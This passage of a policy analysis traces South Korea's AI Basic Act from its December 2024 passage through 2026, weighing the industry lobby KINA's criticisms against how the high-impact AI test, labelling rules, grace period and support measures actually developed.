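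The crisis probably explains why the bill fell behind schedule, but it did not divide the parties over AI. The Legislation and Judiciary Committee approved the bill on 17 December. On 26 December the full Assembly passed it by 260 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Passage of AI Basic Act and Abolition of Dantong Act*.

Civil society groups objected to how little scrutiny the bill had received. Oh wrote in the APC article that the subcommittee had met only twice to review it, although the subject had many contentious points. The committee had also added an exemption for AI used in defence or national security, but the groups had wanted military and intelligence uses on the high-risk list. *Research on AI Policy and Issues in key Areas in South Korea* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) repeated the objections to the exemption and to the weak penalties, but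 Oh co-wrote that report, so it is not an independent source.

Oh also wrote that only civil society had criticised the Act as it passed. The claim holds for the parties in the Assembly, where almost everyone voted in favour, but companies had been complaining anonymously since at least the start of December.

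## KINA's criticism of the passed Act and what became of it, December 2024 to 2026

On 31 December 2024, five days after the vote, KINA's Digital Economy Research Institute issued a paper on what its title called a paradox: a law meant to develop the AI industry might hold it back.

### The paper's charges

The institute first criticized the definition of high-impact AI. According to The Asia Business Daily, it objected that the Act gives no specific standard for when an effect on life, safety or basic rights is significant. A company early in developing a product therefore could not tell whether the rules would cover it. The institute also found no concrete standards for data quality, fairness or ethics.

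It then argued that the duties cost too much. It listed risk assessment, certification and advance assessment of a system's impact, and warned that the administrative work would delay products in a market that changes quickly. This overstates what the Act requires. A company has to manage the risks of high-impact AI, but it only has to try to assess the effects on people's basic rights. Certification comes under Articles 27 to 30, which Sejin Kim and Hodan Omaar (2025), in *통합적 접근의 명암*, class as soft law. (They wrote for ITIF, a Washington think tank that is itself critical of most of the Act's duties.)

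The institute also thought the government had taken too much power and offered companies too little technical and financial support. A complaint alone was enough to start an investigation, a condition the institute considered far too lenient compared with those in other laws.

Finally, the institute argued that the government's leading role in setting technical standards could hurt Korean companies in world markets. It said the Act's restrictions resembled those of the EU's AI Act, while the United States and Japan left companies more freedom, so Korea might fall further behind those two countries. It called for a prompt review and amendment of the provisions that could hinder the industry.

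### From amendment to delay

By 25 February 2025, when Park Sung-ho testified to the Science and ICT Committee, KINA was asking for the Act's support measures to start first and its regulatory parts to follow in stages, after a grace period of two or three years. Park argued that Korea would be the first country to apply such a law in full, so starting with the regulation could burden the whole industry.

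Park repeated three of the institute's complaints in more practical terms. Park said high-impact AI was hard to define and feared that companies could not react quickly if the details were left to lower-level rules and official interpretation. Park asked for labelling exemptions in the decree because the Act itself allowed few. Park also noted the Science Ministry's promise to use its investigative power as little as possible and asked it to protect companies' rights. According to the Asia Business Daily, the worry behind this request was that a competitor could file a false report and bring inspectors to a company's premises.

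The first two requests are in tension, because Park distrusted detail in lower-level rules when it might bring a company under the law but wanted such detail when it would exempt one.

At a press conference on 23 April, Park called for a three-year postponement, the top of the earlier range. A lawmaker had recently introduced a bill for a delay of the same length. It is less clear whether Park now wanted to postpone the whole Act or only its regulations. The Asia Business Daily refers to delaying the Act in its text but the regulations in its headline. The headline is probably closer to what Park meant, since Park also welcomed the Act's legal basis for supporting the industry.

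Park was also less sure about a delay in April, saying, "I am not sure if postponement alone is the best solution." KINA would ask for exceptions and a clearer scope, follow events in Europe and judge the decree once it had seen a draft. Most of Park's criticism was now about labelling. Park asked listeners to imagine a ten-second disclaimer in a short AI voice clip, or a large notice across a beautiful AI-generated video, and questioned whether deepfakes justified labelling everything.

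Within four months, KINA had gone from asking for amendments to asking for a delay, and then to treating a delay as possibly not enough. This was a sensible order for a lobby, because an amendment needed another vote in an Assembly that had just passed the Act almost unanimously, whereas the ministry could write exemptions into the decree by itself.

### The two-step test for high-impact AI

The ministry published a draft decree in September 2025 and took public comments on it from 12 November to 22 December. The Act took effect on schedule on 22 January 2026, without the three-year delay.

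The decree and the ministry's guidelines gave companies more detail than they had when KINA's institute wrote its paper. Lee Geun-woo, a lawyer at Hwawoo, explains in *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (2026) that AI is high-impact if it is used in one of the fields listed in the Act and its effect is serious. Under the guidelines, seriousness depends on how far the risk reaches, how often harm could occur, what a malfunction would cause and how much a person really takes part in the decision. The relevant field is the one in which the AI is used, not the company's industry, so a car-parts maker's hiring tool falls under hiring.

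Suppose a software company sells two products to employers. One corrects typing errors in CVs. It passes the first step because hiring is a listed field, but it fails the second because it only helps with a task and does not decide anyone's chances of being hired. It is therefore not high-impact.

The other product scores and ranks applicants. It is also used in hiring, and in practice it determines who is rejected, so it is high-impact. The software company must meet the duties in Article 34, which include being able to explain the main criteria behind the ranking and publishing contact details for the people supervising the system.

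It cannot easily avoid this by pointing out that a manager makes the final decision. Lee Geun-woo argues that if the manager simply copies the ranking, a human name on the approval form will not count for much. A screen with only an approve button could even be evidence that the human review was a formality.

These two cases are easy. A tool that summarises CVs is harder, because the recruiter still decides but may never learn what the summary left out. The company should record its reasons even when it concludes that its product is not high-impact. If it asks the ministry to confirm that conclusion, the reply can take considerable time and the ministry can extend the deadline, so the company has to allow for the delay when planning a launch. KINA's warning about slower launches is fair here.

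Eight months after the Act took effect, companies were still unsure which systems counted as high-impact. Of the 461 online enquiries the ministry's support desk had received by September 2026, 117 were about this question, according to *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026). Sun Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, told the newspaper that people could still reasonably disagree about what a significant effect was. Sun wanted the Act or another binding rule to settle this, rather than a ministry notice, so that companies could predict the answer.

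Some of the notices were also unfinished. The ministry had published a draft notice on the duties for high-impact AI in March and another on the safety of very powerful models in July, but had finalised neither by 29 October, according to Busan Ilbo's *사내용 AI까지 규제?* (2026). By then, companies had been under these duties for nine months without final rules on how to fulfil them. The institute's criticism that standards were missing has proved more accurate than its other criticisms.

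### Who has to comply

The two-step test determines whether a system is high-impact, but not which company is responsible for it. In October 2025, CCIA (2025), an American technology trade group, complained that the Act and the draft decree used "AI business operator" too broadly and inconsistently. It asked the ministry to separate the duties of developers from those of companies that build AI into their own services.

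Civil society groups had the opposite worry, that the decree exempted too many organisations. They called the resulting regulation "virtually non-existent", as Sangeun Lee of the newspaper Hankyung reported in *Debate intensifies ahead of AI basic Act implementation* (2025). Under the draft, hospitals that use AI for diagnosis, employers that use it for hiring and banks that use it to assess loans counted only as users and had no duties under the Act. In the example above, the software company would have to be able to explain its ranking, but the employer would not have to explain anything to the applicant it rejected. The four groups that commented on the bills in October 2024 had warned of this outcome, using a hospital as their example.

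The groups also objected that the government had added no new fields to the list and had limited "significant impact" to a few specific cases. Hyundai Steel had caused controversy in August 2025 by deploying robot patrol dogs at its Dangjin plant, which critics saw as a way to monitor workers. Under the draft and its guidelines, surveillance systems were generally not high-impact unless they directly threatened life or physical safety. This seems inconsistent with the Act, which names basic rights alongside life and safety. Oh Byung-il, by then director of the Digital Justice Network, added that the EU bans some uses of AI, such as emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, while Korea bans none.

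"Virtually non-existent" goes too far, because companies that sell high-impact or generative AI do have duties. But the groups' example of the hospital, the employer and the bank is strong, because patients, applicants and borrowers deal with these organisations directly. It also suggests that KINA's complaint was incomplete. A definition can be unclear about borderline cases and also leave out a great deal, so making it more precise would not necessarily have made it fairer to the people affected.

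In October 2026, business groups were still unhappy with the division of duties. The Federation of Korean Industries, which represents big business and is separate from KINA, sent the ministry 19 requests for changes. The first was for a rule on AI that companies build for their own staff and share with affiliates. Lee Kwang-wook, another Hwawoo lawyer, wrote in *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* (2026) that using AI for internal work does not by itself make a company an AI business operator. But affiliates are legally separate companies, so a tool they share is not obviously internal.

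The federation also argued that if one company turns another's general office tool into high-impact AI, the company that changed its use should manage the risk. It wanted developers to be required to give their business customers the information they need, whereas at present they only have to try. Civil society groups had asked for the same requirement in 2024, and it is one of the few changes both sides seem to want.

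### Labels

Of the 461 enquiries companies made to the support desk, 212 were about transparency, far more than were about high-impact AI. The labelling rules apply to any product that uses generative AI, while the high-impact rules apply only in the listed fields, so more companies have reason to ask about labelling. The difference therefore does not prove that the labelling rules are harder to understand. Still, Park's shift towards labelling in April 2025 matched what companies later found troublesome.

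The rules turned out less strict than Park had feared. A company may label AI output with a mark that people can see or hear, or with one that only a machine can read, such as data embedded in the file. If it chooses the second, it must also tell people at least once, in text or by voice, that AI made the content. The maker of Park's beautiful video could therefore avoid a permanent notice across the picture. Output that people could mistake for reality needs a clearer notice or label. The rules also exempt cases where the use of AI is already obvious and where a company uses it only for its own internal work. These exemptions are at least part of what Park had asked for in February.

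Critics say that the hidden label is hardly practical, because a company that uses it has to add a notice anyway. One legal expert quoted by 조 thought it would be more efficient to require the developers of AI models to apply hidden labels, because they have the technical means, which a company that only uses another developer's model may lack.

The Act defines generative AI as AI that produces output by imitating the structure and characteristics of its input data. The Federation of Korean Industries fears that this could include systems that only produce scores, probabilities or recommendations, and wants the definition limited to AI made for creating things such as text, pictures and video. The definition also matters to several KINA members, because recommendation systems are central to their business, but KINA is not known to have commented on it.

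### Investigations and the grace period

The Act took effect just under 13 months after the vote. A grace period of at least a year began on that date, during which the government has held back investigations and fines. The earliest the grace period could end is 22 January 2027, about 25 months after the vote.

The grace period is shorter than either of Park's proposals. Park wanted the regulatory provisions themselves to start later, but they already apply, and, as Lee Geun-woo points out, the government has suspended only the sanctions. A company with no risk plan for its applicant-ranking tool is breaking the law today, although it will not yet be sanctioned. The difference could also matter in business dealings, for example if a customer demands proof that its supplier complies.

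The grace period has, for now, removed most of the danger that KINA saw in investigations. It has not resolved the objection itself, since there is no sign that the condition in Article 40 letting a complaint trigger an investigation has changed. Kim and Omaar proposed a narrower remedy than delay, in which the ministry would request only the documents it needs to check compliance and would keep companies' proprietary information confidential. This would protect a company against a malicious competitor while still letting the ministry follow up a well-founded complaint.

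The civil society groups opposed the delay in fines, which weakens the Act considerably in its first year. But the fines are small, so a large company probably benefits more from the absence of investigations than from the absence of fines.

### Support for companies

The criticism that the Act offered too little support looks weakest in hindsight. Kim and Omaar, who disliked much of the regulation, thought the support provisions could become a model for other countries. These provisions let the government fund research, training data and business adoption of AI, and support start-ups, industrial clusters, test sites and data centres.

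KINA's institute had a point in December 2024, because the Act permitted the government to spend money but did not provide a budget. The government's AI budget later rose from 3.3 trillion won in 2025 to 10.1 trillion won in 2026. In February 2026 the government adopted a three-year plan, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), which covers fields including computing infrastructure, talent, new models and regulatory reform.

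Amendments to the Act added further support. Since 21 July 2026, public bodies have had to consider AI products and services first when buying, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년* (2026). In October, Newspim's *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과* (2026) reported that an amendment had passed requiring training data built in government projects to go to a shared platform, the AI Hub.

KINA's largest members may receive less of this than the totals suggest, because Article 17 gives priority to small and medium-sized companies. Kim and Omaar criticised that priority, arguing that large companies are better able to pay for expensive research and compete abroad.

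### The EU and Japan

KINA's comparison of the Act with the EU's AI law is accurate about structure. Both laws single out sensitive uses of AI, put duties on the companies behind them and require labels on AI output. But the comparison is misleading about strictness, because the EU law has outright bans and far higher fines.

Later events strengthened Park's argument about timing. The EU postponed its rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used for hiring and credit scoring, until December 2027. Its transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Both kinds of duty took effect in Korea in January 2026, more than six months before the EU's transparency duties and nearly two years before its rules on hiring tools. Park's February 2025 claim that Korea would be first therefore came true for this part of the law, though largely because the EU slowed down.

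Japan also developed much as KINA had said. It passed its first AI law in May 2025, and the government's one-page summary, *AI法の概要*, lists research, shared facilities, training and a national plan. Businesses must cooperate with government measures, and the state can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and give companies guidance and advice. The summary lists no fines. It mentions existing criminal law and industry-specific laws, so AI companies in Japan still face binding rules, but a seller of applicant-ranking software has fewer AI-specific duties there than in Korea.

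None of this shows that the Act has widened the technological gap. At the February 2025 hearing, the Science Ministry cited a March 2024 survey that put Korea 1.3 years behind the United States. Japan, with its lighter approach, was 1.5 years behind, and Europe was 1.0 year behind. The survey was published before any of these laws applied, so it cannot show whether they affected the gap, but it does not support KINA's argument.

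Park continued to criticise European models in a July 2026 column on platform law, 전자신문's *[ET시론] 디지털 시대의 입법* (2026). Park argued that the EU restrains American Big Tech because it has no strong platforms of its own, whereas Korea has companies that can compete, and copying European rules could damage them. This argument does not apply well to the AI Basic Act, because most of the Act's duties fall equally on Korean and foreign companies.

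### Changing the Act in 2026

In late March 2026, only two months after the Act took effect, the ministry set up a group of 50 people to review it, divided into sections for legal scholars, industry and civil society. A smaller group started turning the results into draft articles in September. An official quoted in ZDNet Korea's *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수* (2026) said the smaller group may write two or more versions of an article where opinions differ sharply. It is not known whether KINA belongs to the industry section.

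*고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) describes nine amendment bills that lawmakers introduced between 22 June and 3 August. Some would help companies. Kim Woo-young's bill would exempt simple editing, such as colour correction, from the labelling duty. Ahn Cheol-soo's would require developers to apply machine-readable labels and service companies to apply visible ones.

Other bills would make the Act stricter. Jeon Jong-deok of the Progressive Party wanted high-impact AI to include systems that assign work to employees or manage them, which would cover some of the uses the decree left out. In 2026 Kim Seong-won, who had sponsored an "allow first, regulate later" bill in 2024, proposed letting the state designate and manage AI models that pose a serious risk to national security or public safety. Kim Woo-young, who had also sponsored such a bill in 2024, wanted lighter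 labelling in 2026.

On 6 November the presidential committee on AI strategy adopted a framework for future AI laws. The government is to amend the AI Basic Act and other existing laws before it writes new ones, except in defence and security, which the Act does not cover (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). The committee's vice-chair, Ha Jung-woo, said that members of the 22nd Assembly had already proposed 477 bills on AI, at more than four times the previous Assembly's monthly rate, as 조 reported. Ha took the number as a sign of how important AI had become, whereas KINA has long treated such numbers as a sign of careless lawmaking. Still, amending existing laws first is close to what Park asked for in a July column warning against new laws that overlap with old ones.

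The ministry planned to propose its own reforms in the last quarter of 2026. By early December there was no sign that it had changed the definition of high-impact AI or the conditions for an investigation, and KINA had made no known public statement on the final decree or any of the year's amendments.
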